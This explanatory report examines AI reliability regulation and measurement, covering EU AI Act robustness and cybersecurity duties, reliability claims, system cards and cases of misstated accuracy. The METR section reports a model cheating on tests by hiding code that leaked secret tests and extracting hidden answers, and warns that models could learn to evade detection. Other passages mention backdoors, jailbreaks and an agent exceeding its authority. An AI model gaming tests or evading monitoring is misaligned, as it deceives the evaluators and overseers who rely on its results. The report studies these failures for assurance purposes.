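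Article 15(5) concerns cybersecurity. A system must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its vulnerabilities to change how people can use it, what it produces or how well it works. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which tampers with ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples, or "model evasion"
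- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model
- model flaws.

"Model flaws" don't belong in a list of attacks, and the term has no settled meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading it as flaws that let someone exploit the model, which would make them vulnerabilities.

### Where the two paragraphs overlap

Nolte and colleagues read Article 15(4), on robustness, as covering accidents and Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, as covering deliberate acts. On this reading, a garbled fax falls under Article 15(4) and a forged letter under Article 15(5), even if both give the tool the same wrong dose. An unaltered photograph that a classifier gets wrong would move from Article 15(4) to Article 15(5) if somebody submitted it to cause the error.

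This division is not consistent across EU texts. The 2019 guidelines counted resistance to attack as part of robustness, and the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the AI Act in 2021. Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, still counts resilience against attempts to alter a system's use as part of technical robustness. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cyberthreats without regard to intent. A certificate under that law can count as evidence of cybersecurity under the AI Act, although the two laws use the word in different senses.

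Some deliberate acts fit neither paragraph well. An engineer who works for the developer and inserts a backdoor is hard to call a third party. A doctor with a valid login who tricks the tool into ignoring its rules is not obviously "unauthorised" either, although Nolte and colleagues would treat such jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter. An agent that exceeds its authority without any attacker, as Replit's did, seems to fall under Article 15(4), as a fault within the system.

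### How much resilience is enough

The classification matters because Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while Article 15(4) requires as much resilience as possible. Nolte and colleagues treat "appropriate" as the general rule and "as resilient as possible" as its meaning for robustness. The provider has to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, balance the Act's requirements against each other, and keep the remaining risk acceptable, but doesn't have to remove every risk. It also has to repeat this assessment as techniques improve.

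For attacks, a system only has to be "resilient", through measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues infer that the law is slightly stricter about accidents, perhaps because providers can control them better. That makes sense for a bug in the import program, but less so for the date fault, which began with a clinic the provider has never dealt with.

The difference in wording could matter when a defence improves resistance to attacks, where the wording is weaker, but worsens ordinary performance, where it is stricter. Adversarial training did this to image classifiers in fog. The Act allows a balance between requirements, so this trade-off may be lawful, but the provider would need test results for both attacks and ordinary performance to justify it.

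### What "consistently" could mean

The Act doesn't define "consistently" or "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues suggest that consistent performance could mean low variance, which is the average squared distance of a measure from its mean over time. They don't specify how low the variance would have to be.

Suppose pharmacists find that 99%, 98%, 97% and 96% of the summaries they check in four successive months are correct. The mean is 97.5% and the variance, in squared percentage points, is

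(1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5²) / 4 = 1.25.

The variance would be the same if the months came in the order 97, 99, 96, 98, although only the original order suggests that the tool is getting worse. Even that decline could be chance. The four figures have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points (the square root of 1.25). If the pharmacists checked 100 summaries a month, a tool with a constant accuracy of 97.5% would produce monthly figures with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. An assessor would therefore need to see the trend and the number of checks as well as the variance.

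Low variance also isn't enough by itself, since a tool that gets exactly 60% of summaries right every month has zero variance. Consistent cybersecurity requires ongoing work because attackers keep improving.

### What the provider must declare

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the system's purpose and the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. For the summariser, these would include faxed records and unfamiliar date formats. Article 15(3) also requires the instructions to declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

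The provider chooses the metrics, and this choice can make a system look more robust than it is. Nolte and colleagues call this risk "robustness hacking". Suppose the hospital tests whether the tool detects that a patient takes a blood thinner, using 1,000 typed records and faxed copies of them. Fifty of the patients take a blood thinner, and the tool never reports one for a patient who doesn't.

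| | Typed | Faxed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners noticed | 49 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 38 percentage points |
| All records right | 999 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | 1.9 percentage points |

A provider could truthfully declare a loss of only 1.9 points even though the tool misses 20 of the 50 patients who matter most. Nolte and colleagues want standards and official guidelines to explain how providers should choose a measure, particularly for assessing robustness.

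### General-purpose models

The language model inside the summariser comes under different rules. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them and documenting the results, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and maintain an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, more than two years before the first duties under Article 15 take effect.

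Article 55 doesn't explicitly require robustness against accidents. Nolte and colleagues conclude that these models don't have to withstand noisy or unfamiliar data, and suggest that this gap may have resulted from difficult negotiations. An accidental failure serious enough to be a systemic risk would still come under the general duty to reduce such risks. The recital on cybersecurity also lists "accidental model leakage" among the threats, so the law doesn't strictly separate accidental threats from deliberate ones.

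Nolte and colleagues also ask whether "adequate" demands less than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. The German, French, Spanish and Italian versions each use one word for both, which suggests that the two mean the same, although the English wording alone could imply a difference.

Garbled faxes are therefore mainly a problem for the summariser's provider, who may know little about how the underlying model works. An amended Article 25 requires the provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

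### The new dates

That amendment comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It postpones the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems for sensitive purposes, such as credit scoring, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

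A system already on sale by the date the Act's requirements apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, and so are later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption could discourage repairs, because redesigning the summariser after an attack might bring it under the Act.

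The Omnibus does not change the wording of Articles 13, 15 and 55, but it allows other ways to satisfy Article 15. If a product meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, authorities will treat it as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws protect people well enough to replace some of the AI Act's requirements. A medical device maker therefore can't yet be sure how much of Article 15 will apply to it.

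### The missing standards

The Act sets no specific thresholds, such as a maximum failure rate. Technical standards are supposed to provide that detail. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish them by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Under a temporary measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft can skip the formal vote if the enquiry, in which national bodies and others comment on it, has a positive outcome. The standards bodies then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, so a first edition may contain mistakes reviewers have already pointed out.

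| Subject | Document | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted in July 2026, in force since 14 October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Entered enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project began on 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project began on 4 August 2026, no draft listed |

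The dates for the quality management standard come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The standard concerns how a company organises its work, so following it doesn't show that a particular system is robust. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews each published standard. A reference to the standard must then appear in the EU's Official Journal before authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching part of the Act.

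The standards for accuracy and robustness are furthest behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from Germany's standards body, originally put both subjects in Part 2. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists that part as transparency, and DIN has new, separate projects for accuracy and robustness. The cybersecurity standard should take about eight months from the start of its enquiry to publication, which the organisers plan for January 2027. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to enter its enquiry by early April 2027 to be published before the first high-risk duties apply, and the Commission would still have to review it.

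The draft cybersecurity standard settles some of the unclear points. The extract of *prEN 18282* from iTeh Standards defines a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation that somebody exploits, and notes that such flaws exist "independently of external attacks". This is close to the reading Nolte and colleagues proposed. The draft also defines prompt injection, which Article 15(5) doesn't name, and covers organisational measures, which the Act explicitly requires only for robustness. Its section on testing has headings for the attacker's knowledge, red teaming and acceptance criteria. The draft doesn't guarantee protection against every attack. A provider may replace an unattainable technique with another if it justifies the choice in its documentation.

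### The American framework

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is voluntary. It lists "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. The first includes accuracy and robustness, and the second covers protection against attacks and recovery from unexpected events. A burst pipe that stops the summariser would raise a question of resilience even though nobody attacked it, so NIST's division depends less on intent than the European one does. NIST also lets each organisation decide how much risk it can accept, whereas a European provider will have to meet a legal requirement.

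### Which view the law takes

The AI Act mostly treats attacks and failures as separate problems. It covers them in separate paragraphs with different wording, and in practice different working groups write the standards for each. But it also partly follows the single-requirement view, because a provider must meet both paragraphs, within one risk management process, before selling the system. This combination is sensible as long as somebody checks the cases in between, such as the engineer's backdoor. The shared-cause view has no clear place in the Act, and a good result under one paragraph doesn't excuse a provider from the other, which is a caution that the experiments on image classifiers support.

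Who checks the evidence depends on the system. Most providers of systems for sensitive purposes will assess themselves, while a medical device that needs outside assessment goes to a body that already examines such devices. Without an approved standard for Article 15, the summariser's provider would have to build its own case, which could contain:

1. the intended use, and the faults and attackers that the claims cover
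2. accuracy on typed and faxed records, with the metrics and the number of records
3. results from deliberately introduced faults, and from tests of the fallback to the pharmacy's list
4. results of attacks by outsiders who knew the defences, with the number of attempts
5. the risks that remain, and why they are acceptable given the state of the art
6. a plan for monitoring the tool in use and testing it again after changes.

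The provider can use the cybersecurity draft as a checklist for the fourth item, but the draft may still change and carries no legal presumption of conformity. The second and third items have no published draft, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether a summariser with a 2% rate of serious mistakes is as resilient as possible.

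## What developers should say about reliability

European law will require providers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate those systems are, but it lets them choose the measure. A developer could therefore describe the hospital's summariser as "99% accurate" without telling the hospital how often its summaries contain mistakes. If the figure refers to single statements, each summary contains twenty of them, and mistakes are independent, about 18% of summaries would contain at least one mistake. If it refers to whole summaries, only 1% would.

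### Three conditions for a valid claim

According to Pan and colleagues, a reliability claim is valid only with a clear definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence.

The definition has to cover how a system works as well as what it delivers. An agent that books the right blood test after opening another patient's record has failed, because it breached someone's privacy. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a reasoning failure if the model reached it by invalid steps. Buyers will struggle to check this because, as Pan and colleagues warn, a model's written reasoning may be an explanation it made up afterwards. They count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the question to a person. Developers should report these handovers separately, since a tool could avoid every failure by handing over every record.

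Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and surroundings for which a claim is made, including any expected changes and attacks. The same model can perform differently under different conditions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the company adds its own safety instructions, than through the API without them. A hospital that uses the model through the API can't rely on results from the website.

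The evidence should combine tests before release with monitoring and incident reports from actual use. This evidence goes out of date when the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change. Results also depend on which tasks the testers chose and who judged the answers, so Pan and colleagues want every published rate tied to a particular version of the test.

### Rewriting "99% accurate"

With invented figures, a claim that meets these conditions could look like this:

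| Part of the claim | What the developer states |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2, which summarises records of adult inpatients for the ward doctor |
| Failure | A false or missing statement that could change treatment, in the judgement of two pharmacists, with a third if they disagree |
| Sample | 2,000 typed records drawn at random from four hospitals whose records played no part in training, March to May 2026 |
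| Result | 20 summaries failed, or 1.0% (95% interval: 0.6% to 1.5%) |
| Other conditions | On 200 faxed records, 12 summaries failed, or 6% (3% to 10%). No tests on children's records |
| Attacks | In June 2026, outside testers who knew the defences tried up to fifteen forged letters on each of 100 records, and changed the medicine list in three |
| Safe response | If a summary contradicts the pharmacy's list, the ward sees only that list. This happened for 35 of the 2,000 typed records |
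| Warnings | The developer tells every hospital about a new kind of failure within two working days of confirming it |
| Expiry | The claim ends when the model, its instructions or the import program changes, or when a hospital receives a new record format |

The tool is still "99% accurate" on typed records in that 1% of summaries failed. But the hospital now knows that faxes are about six times as risky and can keep them away from the tool. It also knows that the ward received correct summaries for about 97% of the typed records (1,945 of 2,000) rather than 99%, because the tool withheld 35.

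The hospital can also test the claim by having its pharmacists check 300 summaries of typed records, which is six days of the tool's output, using the same definition of failure. Ten or more failures would be a good reason to call the developer, because the pharmacists would find that many less than 2% of the time if the true rate were no higher than 1.5%.

The interval assumes that failures are independent, so the developer should also give separate results for the four hospitals. The attack result has no interval because the testers weren't a random sample of future forgers. It includes a date so that the hospital knows how old the evidence is.

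### From model cards to system cards

Developers already publish documents that could contain such a claim. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a short document to accompany each trained model. A model card describes what the model is for, what it isn't for and how its developers tested it, and gives separate results for different groups of people and conditions. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), from IBM, is based on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard. A FactSheet describes a whole AI service, which may contain several models, and includes questions about safety and security. A FactSheet suits a hospital better because the hospital buys a summariser, not just the model inside it.

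System cards in 2026 have become long documents. The one for Claude Opus 4.6 runs to 212 pages. VentureBeat notes that it breaks down the results of prompt injection tests by where the model works, how many attempts the attacker makes and whether extra safeguards are on.

Cards can be less informative about ordinary mistakes. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic summarises the change in hallucination (invented content) as "markedly improved". That phrase would fit a fall from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and a hospital might accept a rate of 1% but not 10%.

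Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has more specific tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on that card, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set calls for tools the model doesn't have, and the other refers to missing attachments or leaves blanks unfilled. The summariser faces the same problem when a letter mentions a scan that nobody attached. In one result, the model avoided inventing anything 84.8% of the time. Every prompt was designed to cause mistakes, so the remaining 15.2% doesn't estimate how often the model invents things in ordinary use.

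Developers sometimes correct a system card after publication. Anthropic revised the card for Claude Opus 4.6 after rerunning eleven test problems with leaks removed. The model still answered eight correctly. It may have relied on the leaks for the other three, although a second run can also go wrong by chance.

A general-purpose model has many uses, so its model card can't give a failure rate for each one, such as summarising patient records. The provider of a summariser built on the model has to measure that. Developers have less excuse for other omissions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information they could publish. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score came from memorised answers. None published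 enough for outsiders to repeat its tests of the model's safeguards.

The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were much more open about acceptable use of their models, where they met 69% of the items on average, than about the models' risks (32%) or measures against those risks (37%).

The average had been 58 a year earlier. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers had since changed the items, made several stricter and added four companies, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. But some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

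The index covers models from 2025 and earlier, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so it can't show whether the 2026 cards are better. It also measures openness rather than reliability, so a company could gain points by publishing a high failure rate. Still, when companies disclose little about how they build a model, buyers have to rely more on their own tests and on monitoring, as Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) points out.

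### One model, three estimates

Even a developer that wants to publish an honest figure has to decide how to score the results. METR (2026) faced this choice when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes in 50% of attempts (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

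METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

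| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given, as the estimate is beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The rule for counting cheating matters because it can change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model solves 8 of 20 tasks honestly, fails 8 and cheats on 4. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those tasks out and 60% if it counts as success. The choice had a much larger effect on METR's estimate, partly because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of its most informative long tasks.

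METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models. METR published all three figures, which let readers see how much the estimate depended on one decision. A company that reported only the largest would have given a figure 24 times the smallest.

All three figures measure capability, not reliability. A time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, and a hospital ward can't use a tool that fails that often. A model that can do eleven-hour programming tasks might still get one patient summary in fifty wrong. A developer making a reliability claim would also decide in advance how to score cheating. Under the definition that Pan and colleagues propose, cheating is a failure even if the answer is right, because the process is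 unacceptable. Someone who wants to know whether a model could do dangerous work may reasonably be less strict, since a clever way around a test can be evidence of ability.

### The case for standard rates

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and want developers to use them as a standard way to report reliability. If every developer ran the same tests on its summariser, none could pick the most flattering measure, and a hospital could compare products and see whether a new version was more reliable than the last.

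The difficulty is that one rate can describe very different risks. Their safety score is

1 − *P*(violation) × average severity of a violation.

An agent that breaks a rule on 1% of tasks, always with the highest severity of 1, scores 0.99, the same as an agent that breaks a rule on 4% of tasks with a severity of 0.25. The first might delete a patient's record, while the second sends appointment letters in the wrong format. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for a similar reason. They treat it as a limit, so other improvements can't offset any decline in safety. They also advise buyers to look at the separate measures that matter for their own use.

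Standard tests can also reward a model for hiding its faults. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected cheating and concealed misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, because this suggested the company would notice worse problems too. METR warned that if later models showed much less misbehaviour, they might have learned to avoid detection. A lower rate of observed misbehaviour is reassuring only if the monitoring has stayed as effective, which the rate alone can't establish.

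### The case for a reliability case

A reliability case, or a safety case when the concern is harm, is a written argument that a system is dependable enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to assurance belongs to this tradition. Its supporters argue that a written argument states the assumptions that a rate leaves hidden, so people can challenge them.

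Pan and colleagues complete such a case for the self-driving cars whose Californian records they analysed. It covers the intended function, operating conditions, definition of failure, metrics, test data, monitoring and limits. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 0.083 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 12,000 miles. A reader who saw only that number might mistake it for a crash rate, but the definition of failure prevents this. Pan and colleagues add that the count misses dangerous driving when nobody took over. Because Waymo's apparent improvement could be due to chance, they recommend more monitoring rather than announcing progress.

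*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) gives developers and assessors a similar structure. For each area of risk, the developer analyses what could go wrong, sets criteria, describes the measures taken and makes an overall assessment. The reliability chapter covers reliability in ordinary cases, robustness, catching the model's errors, estimating uncertainty and keeping all of this under control as the system changes. The criteria depend on what the system is used for, so a tool that sorts job applications needs different ones from a tool that inspects car bodies.

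A developer writing a long case for its product can leave out inconvenient tests, a busy hospital may not read the case, and cases for rival products may be hard to compare. Fixed headings let a reader quickly see whether a section on limits is empty. An outside reviewer can look for missing evidence, and the case can include standard rates. A hospital can then use the rates to narrow ten products down to two, and read the case to help decide whether either one suits its own wards.

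### Findings that could help an attacker

Both approaches favour publishing more, and some security specialists worry that this could help attackers. If the summariser's developer published the exact letter that changed the medicine list, a forger could copy it. They think developers should tell the public that testers found weaknesses, but show only assessors how to exploit them. METR supports a version of this in which developers can share technical details with outside assessors who won't pass them on.

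One reply is that secrecy protects less than it seems to, because attackers search for weaknesses themselves and hospitals can't protect patients from a problem they have never heard of. Another is that a developer can publish the attacks' success rate, the attacker's level of access and the number of attempts without publishing the text of the attacks. This can still help attackers find the product with the highest rate, but it also helps buyers avoid that product.

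When access is restricted, the public also depends on the assessor's freedom to speak. METR needed OpenAI's review and approval to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. They informally understood that the review concerned confidential information, and METR reports that the review didn't lead it to change any conclusion. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR cautions readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. A contract that lets the developer remove technical details but never a conclusion would solve much of this problem.

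Software companies have a compromise called coordinated disclosure:

1. A researcher who finds a weakness reports it privately to the developer.
2. The developer confirms it and prepares a repair.
3. The researcher publishes after the repair or after an agreed deadline, often about 90 days, whichever comes first.

Without the deadline, a developer could keep preparing the repair forever. The researcher also needs a promise that the developer won't take legal action over good-faith research. The transparency index covers both reporting procedures and such promises in a group of items on monitoring after release. Companies met 43% of the items in that group on average, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none.

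The compromise is harder to apply to learned models. A repair may require retraining, and the same attack may work on models from several companies, so the researcher has to warn all of them. Some weaknesses may have no complete repair. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged this about prompt injection in December 2025. If the deadline passes without a repair, the researcher can still describe the kind of weakness and the best protection against it, such as requiring a pharmacist's approval, while keeping the working attack private.

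Disclosure is hardest to decide when a weakness can cause accidents and also help attackers. Hospitals need to know that the tool misreads month-first dates, but a forger could use the same information. The developer should still tell hospitals, because they can ask clinics to write out the month and check the affected letters. If an odd phrase triggers a backdoor, however, a doctor can do little with the phrase itself. The developer can give the phrase to assessors, tell hospitals to stop using the affected version, and publish the details after removing the backdoor. A sensible rule is to disclose whatever lets users protect themselves and to restrict details that are mainly useful for an attack.

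### Evidence on what helps users

These arguments rest mostly on examples and reasoning, but an experiment could test them. Researchers could choose six summarisers whose failures they already know, including one that works badly on faxes and one that is easy to attack. They would randomly assign hospital managers and pharmacists one of four descriptions of each tool: a single accuracy figure, a set of standard rates, a reliability case, or the same case without the details of the tool's weaknesses. Each participant would decide whether to buy the tool, which records to keep away from it and which summaries to check.

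The researchers could then apply those decisions to records with known answers and count the serious mistakes that reached a doctor, the correct summaries lost and the hours spent on checking. Asking participants which description they trusted most wouldn't be enough, because they might choose a confident "99%". Most buyers wouldn't need the longer case if the standard rates led to equally good decisions in less time, but the extra work would be justified if only readers of the case kept faxes away from the weak tool.

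A second part would test how much the full case helps attackers. Two groups of equally skilled testers would get the same number of hours to attack a tool, one with the full case and the other with the shortened one. If the full case raised the testers' success rate from 5% to 6%, and buyers with the shortened case made clearly worse decisions, the developer should publish the details. If it raised the rate to 50%, and buyers did equally well with either version, the developer should give the details only to assessors.

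## How reliability is misstated

The hospital's summariser is invented, but at least four large hospitals in Texas have used a similar product, and its developer's numerical claims about accuracy led to a settlement with the state. Regulators have also accused companies of misleading customers with a product's name and with test results from the wrong kind of material. The wording of a language model's answers can also mislead people.

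### A rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit.

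By the 3/*n* rule, a company would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe hallucinations before it could claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below 1 in 100,000. At ten minutes a summary, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years for one full-time pharmacist. If the company found one severe hallucination, it would need to check about 474,000 summaries in total.

Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by then, so it had plenty of material to check. But complaints from hospitals can't replace those checks. A rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would mean 54 severe hallucinations in that many summaries. If doctors had reported 20, the company couldn't tell whether the true rate was lower than advertised or doctors had missed most of the mistakes.

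The rate also depends on what counts as a severe hallucination. A summary that leaves out a patient's blood thinner hasn't invented anything, so it might not count as a hallucination, even though the omission could kill the patient.

Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, announced the settlement on 18 September 2024. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, if Pieces advertises any measure of its products' output in the next five years, it must either define the measure and explain how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations, including the risk of physical injury from a wrong output. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that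 Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The agreement imposed none.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. It also objected to the state's description of the agreement. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), Pieces said that the agreement dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates and never mentioned the safety of its products, and that nobody had evidence of a risk to the public. It added that the industry had no shared system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries, so the company had spent several years developing one.

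The company's objection to the press release has some merit. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) contains two versions of the main finding: that Pieces "made deceptive claims", and the much weaker version that its figures were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". The release also gives no corrected rate, so a hospital that read it would still not know how often the product fails.

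Pieces' point about classification helps its case less, because if the industry has no shared definition of a severe hallucination, a buyer can't interpret the rate unless the seller defines the term. The agreement now requires Pieces to provide that definition unless an auditor backs the claim.

### A name that promises too much

A product's name can mislead people about its reliability even when no figure is given. From May 2021, Tesla advertised driver-assistance features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both needed an alert human driver, but the company's marketing described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

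California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled in December 2025 that these names were misleading and broke state law. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), a judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect.

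Tesla had already renamed its other driver-assistance feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not suspend the company's licences.

Four days before that announcement, Tesla sued to overturn the finding. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) quotes the company's argument that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the features did not make the car autonomous. According to EVMagz, Tesla also argues that the regulators never proved that consumers were misled.

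A federal appeals court stopped drivers from suing Tesla as a group because nothing showed that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The ruling decided only whether the drivers could sue together, and they have asked the full court to reconsider it.

Tesla's defence depends on whether a warning can correct the impression that a name gives. A driver who has clicked through several warnings can't claim to have had no notice, but experience with the car may support the name more than the warnings. If the car needs correcting once in 3,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year will see this four times, among hundreds of trips on which watching the road made no difference. The DMV argued that Tesla's marketing led to **overreliance**, which means trusting a system more than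 its performance justifies. Making the car more reliable could even increase overreliance, because drivers would have fewer reminders that it makes mistakes and less practice at catching them.

### Tests on the wrong material

A company can also mislead buyers with a genuine test result. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the model behind the tool nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted.

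Two students in Norway, Sivesind and Winje, built the model for a bachelor's thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on summaries of research articles, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Their thesis, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, reports 98.2% accuracy on that kind of text. But Workado sold the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, and said it also worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4.

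The students had also tested the model on non-academic text. Its best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and it identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado could have learned of the problem from these published results, and the model's name, which included the word "academic", was another clue.

The FTC then made a similar mistake in its April 2025 press release. It gave the accuracy on general text as 53% and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. If this figure and the 74.5% come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have recognised 95.8% of the human texts, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. It would then have wrongly flagged about 4% of human texts, whereas a coin toss would flag half.

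The detector still flags too many student-written essays for use in a school. If 100 of 1,000 essays came from an AI, the detector would flag about 53 of those 100 and about 38 of the 900 that students wrote themselves. About four in ten of the accused students would be innocent.

Workado's tool also offered to rewrite text that it had flagged, and one advertisement promised to turn AI text into "undetectable AI content". Rewriting text to get it past a detector is an attack on the detector. An accuracy figure from unaltered research summaries couldn't apply to text rewritten this way, yet Workado was selling customers a tool for producing it.

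The FTC's *Decision and Order* took effect in August 2025 and lasts twenty years. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order imposes no fine, but it bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work without reliable evidence, and it required the company to email its subscribers about the case. Workado must also keep records that explain why its test data suit the expected uses and how it kept training data out of the tests. Two campaign groups asked the FTC to require independent testing as well, but the FTC declined because it considered the duty to hold evidence enough. Workado therefore judges its own evidence unless the FTC asks to see it.

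Hospitals have had a similar experience with a tool from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. The tool estimates which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on records from the University of Michigan's hospital. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, it scored the first higher 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. At the alert level they tested, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. It also raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

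These figures are for an old version. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. That should reduce the mismatch between test and use, but each hospital now has a slightly different model, so a result from Michigan is an even less reliable guide to how the model performs at a hospital in Ohio.

### What people read into an answer

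Users of a language model seldom see a failure rate while they work, so they have to judge from an answer's wording whether to believe it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well people do this.

The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each of them 40 questions with a model's answers. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its own answer. Users don't normally see this probability.

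The models' confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones much better than people's confidence in those answers did. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. For people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was 59% to 60%; guessing would give 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

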